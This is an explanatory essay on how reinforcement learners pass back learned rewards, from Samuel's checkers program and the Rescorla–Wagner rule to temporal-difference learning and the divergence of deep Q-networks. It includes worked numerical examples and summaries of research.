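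None of these experiments tested a closed loop, in which two signals lead only to each other. The model by Enquist and colleagues, which attaches a small penalty to every neutral situation, suggests that the signals in such a loop would lose their value. With a penalty of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, two signals that both start with a false value of 1 each lose 0.02 per update and reach zero after 50 updates. They cannot raise each other's values, because each value moves towards the other instead of adding to it. It is uncertain whether animals learn this way. Todd and Holmes (2022), in *How common is a common error term?*, say that nobody yet knows whether prediction errors control higher-order conditioning as they are thought to control learning about food itself.

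A weaker form of Minsky's suggestion could still be true. Perhaps animals whose learned rewards faded too slowly kept rewarding themselves for nothing and left fewer descendants. Fading would then have evolved to keep learned rewards stable, with the drawback of short chains, as with a small discount factor in a learner. Experiments on living animals cannot rule this out. But this fading, called extinction, is useful even to an animal that never chains rewards, because it stops the animal from responding to signals that no longer mean food.

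## Learning from the next estimate, 1959 to the 1990s

In Minsky's feedback loop, each signal keeps adding to the value of the other, however high that value already is. A learner can avoid this by passing back only the part of a learned reward that it did not already expect. If a rat expects the last corridor to be worth 1 and finds it worth 1, it has nothing to pass back. The model of Enquist and colleagues, in which values move towards each other instead of adding up, follows this principle. Researchers had reached the same principle decades earlier through a program that played checkers and through experiments on conditioning.

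### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for the IBM 704 that learned, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than he did. The program scored positions by adding up weighted features, such as mobility and control of the centre. To choose a move, it looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest. This gave the present position a second score, based on where play was likely to lead.

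Samuel wanted the program to learn from every move, without waiting for the end of the game, but its only measure of progress was the formula he was trying to improve. He solved this by relying on the look-ahead. Even a crude formula becomes useful if the program applies it far enough ahead. If a formula only counts pieces, its score doesn't reflect a capture two moves away, but the score drops once the program looks past the capture and counts the pieces left.

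At each turn, the program therefore compared two numbers: the direct score of the position at its previous turn, and the look-ahead score of the position it now faced. Samuel called the difference delta. If the direct score had been 4 and the look-ahead score was 7, delta was 3, and the features that had counted in the position's favour deserved more weight. A negative delta suggested the opposite. (The program did not change the weights by delta itself. It kept a record of how often each feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations.)

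A position with a high score raises the score of the position before it only if that earlier score was too low. Correcting one estimate with another, instead of with a final outcome, is now called bootstrapping. It can considerably extend how far ahead a program looks. In a simpler version, Samuel's program stored positions with their look-ahead scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, the new score effectively looked six moves ahead. The program could store that score too, and later use it to produce a nine-move score.

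### A score that agrees with itself

Samuel argued that if the direct score always matched the look-ahead score, the program would in effect be looking ahead to the end of the game. In a footnote he admitted that this was a fallacy. The formula might come to measure something unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. Both scores would then be 64 for every position. Delta, the difference between them, would always be zero, so the program would never correct the formula even though it was useless for choosing moves.

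To prevent this, Samuel included a piece-advantage term that the program could not alter. It compared the two sides' pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. If the look-ahead reached a capture, this term changed, so delta was zero only if the other features had already accounted for the capture. The piece count is an outside signal because the program's evaluation of a position does not affect it. The term also defined the program's goal. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

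The safeguard is incomplete. Sutton and Barto point out in their textbook that the adjustable weights could still cancel the fixed term. If some combination of other features fell by 1 whenever the piece advantage rose by 1, the total would again be constant. Piece advantage can also become the wrong target, as it did for the chess program that took pieces even when doing so lost the game.

Actual results also affected the learning, though less often. During self-play, a version called Alpha changed its formula after every move, while a version called Beta kept its own. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated Alpha's formula as a bad one and set its largest weight to zero. But many games ended early, and then the program itself determined who was ahead.

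Samuel also used a form of discounting. With two kings against one, nearly every move still allows an eventual win, so a program that checks only whether a position is winning may keep moving forever without finishing the game. His program reduced the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, so it chose quick wins and slow defeats. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed without a way to direct play toward a win.

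Even so, learning was unsteady. At one stage, the program compared a new look-ahead score with an old direct score that it had calculated before its latest change of weights. Samuel likened the resulting oscillations to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in a feedback loop, and fixed them by recalculating the old score with the new weights. In the first 28 games, at least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point, and Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. He then made several changes, including making the program learn less when a position turned out better than it had estimated, because opponents' bad moves had often misled the program. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable and that he had not played enough games to show that learning was completely stable.

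### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Psychologists found evidence of a similar subtraction in animals. Suppose a rat learns that a light comes before a shock. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by the same shock. The rat learns little about the tone, even though a shock follows it every time. Rats that receive the light and the tone together from the beginning learn more about the tone. Leon Kamin reported this effect in the late 1960s and called it blocking, because the first signal blocks learning about the second.

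Minsky's unit U would not show blocking if it simply measured how often a signal accompanies reward, because the tone accompanies the outcome as reliably as the light does. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains the difference. After each trial, the value V of every signal present changes by

ΔV = α(R − total V)

where R is the strength of the outcome, α is the speed of learning and total V is the sum of the values of all the signals present. Suppose that R is 1, α is 0.1 and the light already has a value of 1. When the tone joins it, the total is still 1, so the error is zero and the tone learns nothing. If both signals start at 0, each gains 0.1 on the first trial and 0.08 on the second, and each eventually reaches 0.5.

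The rule also predicts that a surprising outcome will restore learning. If the shock doubles in strength when the tone appears, the error is 1 and the tone gains value. *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem* cites experiments with this result. But it also cites experiments in which leaving out an expected second shock restored learning. Under the rule, the missing shock makes the error negative and should give the tone a negative value. Surprise apparently also affects learning in a way the rule doesn't include, perhaps by drawing the animal's attention to the new signal.

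A more serious limit here is that R includes only the primary outcome. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* that the rule treats each trial as a single event and cannot explain higher-order conditioning. When a black square precedes a metronome and no food follows, R is 0, so the square should gain nothing, but in Frolov's experiment it did make the dog salivate. The Rescorla–Wagner rule therefore prevents runaway growth by ruling out reward chaining.

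### Prediction error

To restore chaining, a learner can count the value of the next situation as part of the outcome. If it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a primary reward r, the prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the learner corrects its old estimate by a fraction of this error:

new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

Suppose the last corridor of the maze has a value of 1, the corridor before it has a value of 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The first time the rat passes from the earlier corridor to the last one, δ is 0.9 and the earlier corridor's value rises to 0.09. The next time, δ is 0.81 and the value rises to 0.171. As the value approaches 0.9, the error approaches zero, so further visits to the last corridor add less and less. Meanwhile, the earlier corridor's value can raise the value of the corridor before it in the same way.

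In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used this error to train a program to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The program's only reward was a signal of −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. The program divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 regions. One part, the adaptive critic, learned how close each region was to failure. A second part chose whether to push the cart left or right, and learned using the critic's prediction errors as its reward.

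This arrangement penalizes a push for making a fall likely, before the pole falls. Suppose that the pole nearly always falls from a certain region, which therefore has a value of −1, and that γ is 0.9. A push that moves the cart there from a region with a value of −0.2 produces an error of −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, so the program becomes less likely to repeat it. When the pole then falls, the error is −1 + 1 = 0 because the critic had already predicted the fall, so the last push is not penalized.

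Prediction errors also remove the net reward that the rat in the first section gained by stepping in and out of the last corridor. With γ at 0.9, the last corridor is worth 1 and the corridor before it 0.9. Stepping in produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Stepping back out produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so each round trip leaves the rat worse off.

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton named these methods temporal-difference learning and gave them a general theory. He also explained why learning from the next estimate can work better than learning from the final outcome. Suppose a game player reaches a new position, which leads to a familiar position that loses nine times in ten, but the player wins this game by luck. A player who learns only from final results will conclude that the new position is good, while one who learns from the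 next estimate will conclude, more sensibly, that it is bad.

Sutton tested the idea on a random walk along a row of five places. The walker started in the middle, moved left or right with equal probability, and finished when it stepped off either end. The task was to predict the chance of finishing on the right, which is 1/6 from the leftmost place and 5/6 from the rightmost. Programs that learned from later estimates made smaller errors than a standard method that used only final outcomes, when both were trained on the same few walks. This advantage depends on the later estimates being reasonably good. Early in learning they may be worthless, and the learner then passes their errors back to earlier estimates.

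### The two signals again

In the example from Minsky's machine, A and B led only to each other, and each gained a tenth of the other's strength in every round. Prediction error changes the rule to

new A = A + 0.1 × (r + γB − A)

new B = B + 0.1 × (r + γA − B)

If nothing outside the loop rewards either signal, r is 0, and if the learner does not discount, γ is 1. When A and B both stand at 1, each error is 1 − 1 = 0 and neither value changes. The runaway growth has stopped, but the false values remain, and any other equal pair would be just as stable. Unequal values move toward each other. If A starts at 0.02 and B at 0, both approach 0.01, where the errors are 0. This is the same weakness as in Samuel's square-counting formula, since A and B match but neither has anything to do with reward.

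Discounting removes the false values. With γ at 0.9, each signal in an equal pair keeps 0.9 of its own value in each round and receives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of that value from the other, so its value shrinks by 1 per cent per round. About 61 per cent of the original value is left after 50 rounds, and 37 per cent after 100. The value falls below a hundredth of the original after 459 rounds. With γ at 0.99, which allows a learner to handle much longer chains, this takes about 4,600 rounds.

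A steady reward gives the signals in the loop a real value. If the learner receives r at every step and γ is 0.9, the errors vanish when V = r + 0.9V, so V = 10r. With r at 1, two signals that start at 0 reach about 3.9 after 50 rounds and 6.3 after 100, then approach 10 more and more slowly. Without discounting, the total future reward has no limit, and both values rise by 0.1r every round, without end.

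### Why false values fade

The two-signal loop is a special case. The same argument covers any number of situations, provided that the learner keeps a separate value for each one, as in a table. Suppose that the learner follows a fixed policy. Let r(s) be the average reward on the step after situation s, and let P(s′|s) be the probability that s′ comes next. A full update, with α equal to 1, replaces each value V(s) with

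TV(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next situations. Now take two different tables of values, V and W, and call the largest gap between them d. Updating both tables adds the same rewards to each, so the rewards cancel when one table is subtracted from the other:

|TV(s) − TW(s)| = γ |Σ P(s′|s)(V(s′) − W(s′))| ≤ γd

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is an average of the gaps and cannot exceed the largest one. Each update therefore shrinks the largest gap to at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction.

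Repeated updates therefore settle on a single table. Each update changes the table by at most γ times as much as the previous one did, so the values approach a table that the update leaves unchanged. There is only one such table, because the gap d between any two would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d is 0. This table contains the correct values, the average discounted rewards still to come under that policy. The starting values don't affect it, however large or mistaken they were. If no reward exceeds r in size, no correct value exceeds r/(1 − γ) in size.

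A learner that moves only a fraction α of the way multiplies the gap by at most 1 − α(1 − γ). With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, this factor is 0.99, as in the two-signal loop. With γ at 1 the factor is 1, so the proof still guarantees that the gap won't grow, but not that it will shrink. The argument also works if the learner always assumes it will take the best available action, because the maximums of two sets of estimates never differ by more than the largest difference between their estimates for the same action.

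A real learner sees one random outcome at a time and updates one situation at a time. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a table of action values still converges to the correct values, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. The first condition matters for learned rewards because if the rat never goes back to the side passages A and B, their false values stay in the table. The proof does not show that the reward itself is the right one, and it does not cover learners that compute the values of different situations from shared adjustable numbers.

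### The bucket brigade

John Holland, who had worked with Rochester on the 1956 simulation of nerve networks, arrived at a similar scheme through an economic analogy. In the 1970s and 1980s he developed classifier systems, which consist of many if–then rules that post messages for one another. When several rules could respond to a message, they compete by bidding a fraction of their strength. A winning rule passes its bid to the rule that posted the message, and a rule that is active when reward arrives collects it. Holland called the method the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire, and compared the rules to middlemen who buy from suppliers and sell to customers.

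Suppose each rule in a chain bids a tenth of its strength, and the last rule receives 1 each time the chain succeeds. The last rule's strength rises until it reaches 10, where it gives up as much as it receives. Its bids then raise the strength of the rule before it to 10, and so on back to the start. Each time the chain runs, each earlier rule's strength changes by a tenth of the next rule's strength minus a tenth of its own, which is the prediction-error update with α at 0.1 and γ at 1.

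In the bucket brigade, a rule loses the strength it passes to its predecessor, whereas in Minsky's channel a signal can make its predecessor rewarding without losing any strength. Every gain for one rule is therefore a loss for another, and new credit can come only from outside. If two rules that activate only each other start with strengths of 0.02 and 0, their total is still 0.02 after 50 rounds. If strength were copied instead of transferred, the total would be about 2.3.

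But the payments alone don't remove false credit. The two rules can pass the same 0.02 back and forth indefinitely, like an undiscounted pair of values. Designers can fix this by taxing the rules. A tax of 1 per cent per round leaves 61 per cent of the false credit after 50 rounds, as discounting did above. The tax also weakens useful rules that wait a long time for their next payment.

### Dopamine and an error that learning cannot cancel

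In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of some brain cells is much like a prediction error. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. They fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the cue triggers the burst and the reward no longer does.

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), asked what would happen if a drug interfered with the error itself. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected it. Redish modelled this with an extra quantity, D, that represents the surge. Leaving aside some details of timing, his prediction error is the larger of two numbers:

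δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The maximum keeps the error from ever falling below D, so the value of taking the drug rises with every dose, without limit. With an ordinary reward of 1, a D of 0.025, an α of 0.1 and nothing further to come, the value passes 1 after about 36 doses. Each further dose adds 0.0025, so the value doubles after another 400. The values of the situations that lead to the drug rise with it. If D were simply added to the error, without the maximum, the value would settle at 1.025, as if the reward were slightly larger.

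A false outside signal drives the growth, not a circle of learned rewards. The growth is steady, unlike the explosive growth in Minsky's loop. Discounting cannot stop it either, because D remains after the discounted estimates cancel out.

Redish used simulations to connect the model with known features of addiction. The simulated learner sometimes chose an alternative reward over the drug, depending on the size of that reward and how often it had already taken the drug. This agrees with evidence that people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is more money. When costs rose, the learner cut back on the drug less sharply than on natural rewards. Redish also cited an experiment in which both cocaine and the signal for it raised dopamine in trained rats, whereas a natural reward should stop raising dopamine once the animal expects it.

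He thought values in the brain were highly unlikely to grow without limit, because the body tends to compensate for a drug's effects. In another simulation, each dose reduced the effectiveness of dopamine by 1 per cent. The values then stayed finite, and the behaviour was similar.

### Testing the model with cocaine

Blocking can test whether cocaine always produces a positive error. Normally, the error falls to zero once a first signal predicts the reward, so a second signal added later gains no value. If cocaine keeps the error positive, the second signal should gain value too, so Redish predicted that cocaine would not show blocking.

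Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in rats in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking occurred. Rats already trained with one signal paired with cocaine learned less about a second signal than rats without that training. This is difficult to reconcile with an error that never falls below D, though cocaine could still have some direct effect on the error.

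A second experiment tested a different consequence of the same equation. If a drug can produce only positive prediction errors, even a smaller dose than expected should raise the value of the lever that delivers it. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats to press two levers for large doses of cocaine, then reduced the dose from one. The rats came to prefer the other lever, as they would if the smaller dose produced an ordinary negative error. Choice experiments by Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, also suggest that rats value cocaine less than researchers had assumed, which fits poorly with a value that keeps growing.

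The evidence on nicotine is less clear. In *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders*, 134 rats had ten daily sessions with one signal and then further sessions with a second signal added. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking. An error that learning cannot cancel might therefore exist for some drugs in some animals, but a result from one subgroup is weaker support than an effect across all the rats would be.

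Other researchers kept much of Redish's model but changed the part that had failed. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), long exposure to the drug raises the level that a reward must exceed before it counts as a gain. This version predicts both blocking with cocaine and greater impulsivity about ordinary rewards in long-term users. Redish had by then adopted a broader explanation. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), Redish, Jensen and Johnson attribute addiction to faults that can arise at several points in decision-making, of which a false prediction error is only one.

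## When shared estimates make the loop diverge, 1995 to 2026

The proof that false values fade assumes a table, in which correcting one value doesn't change the others. Few real problems allow this. A video game can show more screens than any computer could list, so a program has to compute its values from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, as Samuel's checkers program did. Researchers call this function approximation. It lets a program estimate values for situations it has never encountered, because correcting the estimate for one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. But the program corrects each estimate toward a target based on the value of the next situation, which is often similar to the present one, so each correction may also move the target.

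### Two places and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. Two places share a single weight, w. The estimated value of the first place is w, and that of the second is 2w. The first place leads to the second, and there is no reward anywhere, so w should be 0.

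Suppose that the learner updates only the first place. Its prediction error is γ × 2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w, so each update gives

new w = w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, every update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 50 updates w is about 47 times its original size. If w starts at 1, the first place has a value of 1 and a target of 1.8. The first update raises w to 1.08, but this also raises the second place's value from 2 to 2.16 and the target to 1.944. The gap between estimate and target therefore grows from 0.8 to 0.864. If a table stored each value separately, the second place would have stayed at 2 and the first would have converged to 1.8.

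Any γ above one half makes w grow. A smaller γ would make it shrink, but would also rule out long chains.

The learner could also stop the growth by updating the second place. Suppose this place leads back to itself nine times in ten and otherwise ends the run. Its average target is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2w = 1.62w, which is less than its value of 2w, so an update there reduces w by 0.1 × 2 × 0.38w = 0.076w. The factor of 2 is there because the second place's value changes twice as fast as w. A learner that follows the path makes ten of these updates, on average, for every update of the first place, and the eleven updates together cut w roughly in half.

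The result therefore depends on which experience the learner uses. Including the second place does not always stop w from growing. With γ at 0.99, a learner that updates the two places equally often still increases w by about 5 per cent with every pair of updates.

### Baird's counterexample

The learner in this example has only one weight for two places, so it cannot set their values independently. Adding weights does not necessarily solve the problem, as Baird (1995) showed with a counterexample in *Residual Algorithms*. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven places and eight weights, so the learner could store any set of seven values exactly. There is again no reward, so every correct value is 0.

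Each of the first six places has its own weight, and its value is twice that weight plus a shared weight, w₈. The value of the seventh place is w₇ + 2w₈. The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh place, but it updates all seven places equally often. In the textbook's version, w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so the first six places start with a value of 3 and the seventh with a value of 12.

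With γ at 0.99, the target for every place is 11.88. Each of the first six places is 8.88 too low, so correcting them pushes w₈ up six times. The seventh place is only 0.12 too high, so its correction pushes w₈ down very slightly. With α at 0.01, one round of updates raises the first six values by about 0.89 and the seventh by about 1.06. The target therefore rises more than the six estimates being corrected toward it, and the weights eventually grow without limit.

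A learner that followed the policy itself would spend nearly all its time in the seventh place, where the corrections reduce the false value.

### What a learner's own experience guarantees

In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that when a learner uses the policy's own experience and computes each value as a weighted sum of fixed features, the weights converge with probability 1. The result requires a fixed policy, suitable step sizes, and updates to places as the learner passes through them. The proof again uses a contraction, but it measures the gap between two sets of values by an average that weights each place by how often the learner visits it.

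The weights may still settle on poor values. The proof guarantees only that the final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. The parameter λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how far the learner relies on outcomes instead of its next estimate. When λ is 0, the learner relies only on its next estimate, and the bound is 10 times the smallest error if γ is 0.9, or 100 times if γ is 0.99. When λ is 1, the learner relies only on outcomes, and the final error is the smallest possible.

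Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also showed that relaxing the conditions can make learning diverge. For any way of sampling places that differs from the policy's own, there is a problem and a set of features for which learning diverges. They constructed another case in which a learner diverges while learning from its own experience, because its values are not weighted sums of features. They called this case somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave the same way.

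A learner that is trying to improve changes its policy as it learns. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* showed that the weights of two popular methods may oscillate forever but must stay within a bounded region. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, by Fairbank and Alonso, gave examples of other methods that diverge even when the learner follows a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

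Sutton and Barto blame divergence on the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning, which they call the deadly triad. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from another policy's data, and it is useful because it lets a program reuse old experience. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the usual rule that any two of the three are fine but all three together may be unstable. This rule is a little too simple, since Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's contrived case diverged without off-policy data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also points to an example of divergence in on-policy learning.

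### Target networks

The deep Q-network, which learned to play many Atari video games in the 2010s, has all three ingredients. Its neural network computes a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The target for that value is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation. The program stores its past moves and learns from random samples of them, so much of its data comes from older policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this design inherits the danger in Baird's example.

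To reduce the risk of divergence, the program keeps a second copy of the network, called a target network, and computes targets from it. The program only occasionally updates the copy to match the original, so the learned targets stay fixed for a while, as they would in a table.

In the two-place example, the copy keeps the second place's value at 2 while w rises from 1 towards 1.8. If the learner refreshes the copy every 50 updates, w grows about 1.8-fold in that time instead of 47-fold. But the refresh then raises that value to about 3.6, and w starts to rise again. After 500 updates, w is about 350 times its original size. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that a target network slows divergence in this example without preventing it. In a larger problem, the delay may still help by giving the learner time to correct its estimate for the next situation from other data.

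### Overestimation and double estimators

Taking the maximum in the target also causes overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so its average is 0.5, although neither estimate is too high on average. With ten such actions, the average maximum is almost 1.

Bootstrapping compounds this overestimation. If every target is too high by 0.5 before discounting and γ is 0.9, the excess b in the values grows until b = 0.9(b + 0.5), which gives b = 4.5. The loop is stable, but the final excess is nine times the original.

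A double estimator uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chosen action's score is correct on average, because an action overestimated in the first set is no more likely to be overestimated in the second. Double DQN, a widely used version, chooses the action with the current network and scores it with the target network. Their errors are not fully independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one.

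*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two estimators on separate parts of the data and uses each to score the other's choices. This reduced overestimation and improved play compared with Double DQN. However, less overestimation did not always lead to better play, because the changes that reduced it also affected learning in other ways. Double estimators would not help in the two-place example, which has only one action and therefore no choice to score.

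### How often deep networks diverged in 2018

The success of deep Q-networks was puzzling because small examples diverge so easily. To find out how common divergence was, van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 versions of the program on 57 Atari games, running each combination three times. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100 in size. They called any larger estimate soft divergence.

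No run produced values that grew without limit, but impossible values, those above 100, were common. They appeared in 61 per cent of runs with ordinary Q-learning, which uses neither a target network nor a double estimator, and in 33 per cent of runs with a version that corrected for overestimation but took its scores from the current network. Versions with target networks were the most stable. The one that also used the double estimator produced impossible values in about 10 per cent of runs.

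Each part of the triad affected how often learning produced impossible values. Ordinary Q-learning did so in 94 per cent of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in only 21 per cent when it used ten steps of actual reward first. The rate rose from 52 to 77 per cent as the program replayed its most surprising moves more heavily, which took its data further from the policy's own. Larger networks played better, but the rate for ordinary Q-learning rose from 53 per cent with the smallest networks to 67 per cent with larger ones. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they might behave more like tables.

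Values often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they added a second adjustable number, u, to the two-place example, making the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). Both values grew at first and then converged to 0. Extra flexibility can therefore let a learner recover, even if it doesn't prevent the initial growth.

Agents with impossible value estimates usually played worse. Some with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the best actions still had the highest estimates despite the inflation.

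### Changing the update or the network

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) explains that bootstrapping methods can diverge because they usually don't minimise a fixed objective. The ordinary update changes the parameters w as if the target were fixed, although the target also depends on w. Gradient temporal-difference methods minimise a fixed measure of error and account for how w affects both the estimate and the target.

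In the two-place example, the error is (2γ − 1)w. To reduce its square, the learner has to reduce w, and the update becomes

new w = [1 − α(2γ − 1)²]w

With the same α and γ, each update multiplies w by 0.936, and after 50 updates less than 4 per cent of it remains. Baird's residual algorithms use this approach. It is harder to apply when the next situation is random, because a single sample mixes the learner's error with chance. Later gradient methods use a second set of weights to estimate the average error, and they can converge on off-policy data when values are weighted sums of features. But van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had mostly not extended them to neural networks and that few people used them in practice.

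In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Achiam, Knight and Abbeel looked for conditions under which a network behaves more like a table of separate values. They used a linear approximation of the deep Q-learning update to study when the update would be a contraction. From this analysis they developed a method that learned stably on simulated robot tasks without target networks or multiple estimators.

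Another approach is to normalise the signals inside the network, for example with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer so that their average is 0 and their spread is constant. A crude equivalent in the two-place example is to rescale the features 1 and 2 to the same size. Both places would then have the value w, and each update would multiply w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.99, so the false value would fade. The learner could no longer tell the places apart, which does no harm here only because both are worth 0.

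*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a proof of stability for real networks. Layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights limit the terms that can make learning unstable, and a wide enough layer then meets the condition for stability.

Practical results are less uniform. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) examines batch normalization, which normally rescales signals using averages from the current batch of data. Using these averages when the policy learns from the value network's scores produced badly biased values and poor performance. Using stored averages at that step made learning stable, though it worked poorly in one task when the program kept only a small store of experience.

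Making training more stable can also reduce performance. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied soft actor-critic, a method that learns a policy and its values together, with each piece of data reused many times. How fast the values grew in the first 15,000 steps helped to predict which runs would explode soonest, even though the values were typically still over a hundred times smaller than the level that would stop a run. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.78 for a simulated two-legged walker and 0.98 for a four-legged one. Layer normalisation slowed the growth and prevented explosions in the two-legged task at a moderate rate of reuse, but the walker also earned less reward.

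Growing values can harm the policy even if they rank the actions correctly. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how inflated values make policy updates depend on the size of the values instead of the quality of the actions. Rescaling the values before the policy used them kept those updates within bounds, but it didn't remove the source of the problem, because the value network's own update remained sensitive to scale.

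### A self-reinforcing loop in an Atari game

In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe what they call a self-reinforcing trap, a loop that needs a real reward to start it.

Suppose a program learning to play the Atari game *Alien* moves left and earns a point. It raises its value for moving left on that screen. The next screen looks almost the same, so the shared weights also raise the value of moving left there, until it becomes the highest-valued action. The program then uses that inflated value in the target for the original move, which raises both values again. The program has received one point, but it values the move as if moving left would keep earning points.

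Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern by counting how often the highest-valued action on the next screen was the same as the action just taken. *Alien* has 18 actions and the program learned from 32 moves at a time, so chance alone would give about two matches in each set. The count stayed well above that during training. This supports their account but doesn't prove it, since a player moving left along a corridor often has good reason to continue.

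They argue that the inflation has a limit if the program replays a single rewarded move repeatedly. If the value on the next screen rises together with the value on the present one, the update is approximately

new Q = r + γQ

which settles at r/(1 − γ). This prevents runaway size, but with γ at 0.99, the value of a move that really leads to only one point is still a hundred times too high.

The limit also depends on how the two screens share weights. If the value on the next screen were always twice the value on the present one, as in the two-place example, the update would be r + 2γQ, and Q would grow without bound for any γ above one half. The argument therefore explains why one kind of inflation stops but does not show that deep Q-learning is stable in general.

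To fix this, the researchers stopped the program from choosing the same action again when it computed the target for a move that had earned a positive reward. They also used several networks to choose and score actions, capped the targets, and reset layers in which a few weights had become unusually large. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with limited experience, the complete method had a median score of 1.045 times the human score, compared with 0.917 for BBF, a strong earlier program. BBF had the higher average, at 2.247 against 1.799.

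The evidence for the ban on repeated actions is weaker than these totals suggest. When the researchers tested it separately on four games, it clearly helped only in *Alien*. In the other three it made little difference, and the program sometimes did slightly better without it. The researchers suggest that some self-reinforcement may help when rewards are rare. The ban also makes the target too low whenever repeating the action is the best choice.

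### When acting on an error does not correct it

In simple problems, a learner tends to discover its own mistakes. If it overrates one of several slot machines, it will play that machine, see the poor payout and lower its estimate. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this corrective feedback and argue that learners that bootstrap may not get it.

If the rat overrates side passages A and B, which lead only to each other, a visit to A seems to confirm its value because B's estimate is also high. If each passage had its own entry in a table, discounting would eventually remove the error, but when the estimates share weights, updates elsewhere can keep restoring it.

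Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven situations. In each run, the learner starts at the root, makes two choices and ends at one of four leaves, where the reward is. A learner that chooses at random passes through the root every time but reaches any particular leaf only once in four runs on average. It therefore updates the root most often and the leaves least, even though the root's value depends on the leaves' values. Some situations also share weights, so a mistaken update near the root can spoil a correct value elsewhere. A learner that updates the leaves first and works back to the root reaches the correct values in only a few rounds.

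The researchers then trained small neural networks on problems whose correct values they could calculate. They gave the networks every possible move and its result, so a lack of exploration could not cause a failure. Errors still tended to increase for long periods in the situations that the policy visited most. In a comparison problem where the network learned from true values, visiting a situation reduced the error there until learning was complete.

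They also proved that in one family of problems with 2ᴴ situations, the number of complete updates the learner needs to reach the correct values, if it reaches them at all, grows at least in proportion to 1/γᴴ. With γ at 0.9, 1/γᴴ is about 194 when H is 50 and about 38,000 when H is 100. This delay occurs even though the weights can represent the correct values almost exactly and the learner uses data from its own policies. The result doesn't contradict Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof, because that proof assumes a fixed policy and this learner changes its policy as its values change.

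Their method, DisCor, gives more weight to moves whose targets are likely to be accurate, so that learning spreads back from reliable values. On several robot tasks, including a set of ten that one program had to learn together, DisCor's final success rate was 50 per cent higher than soft actor-critic's. But the correct values aren't available during training, so DisCor also has to estimate how accurate each target is.

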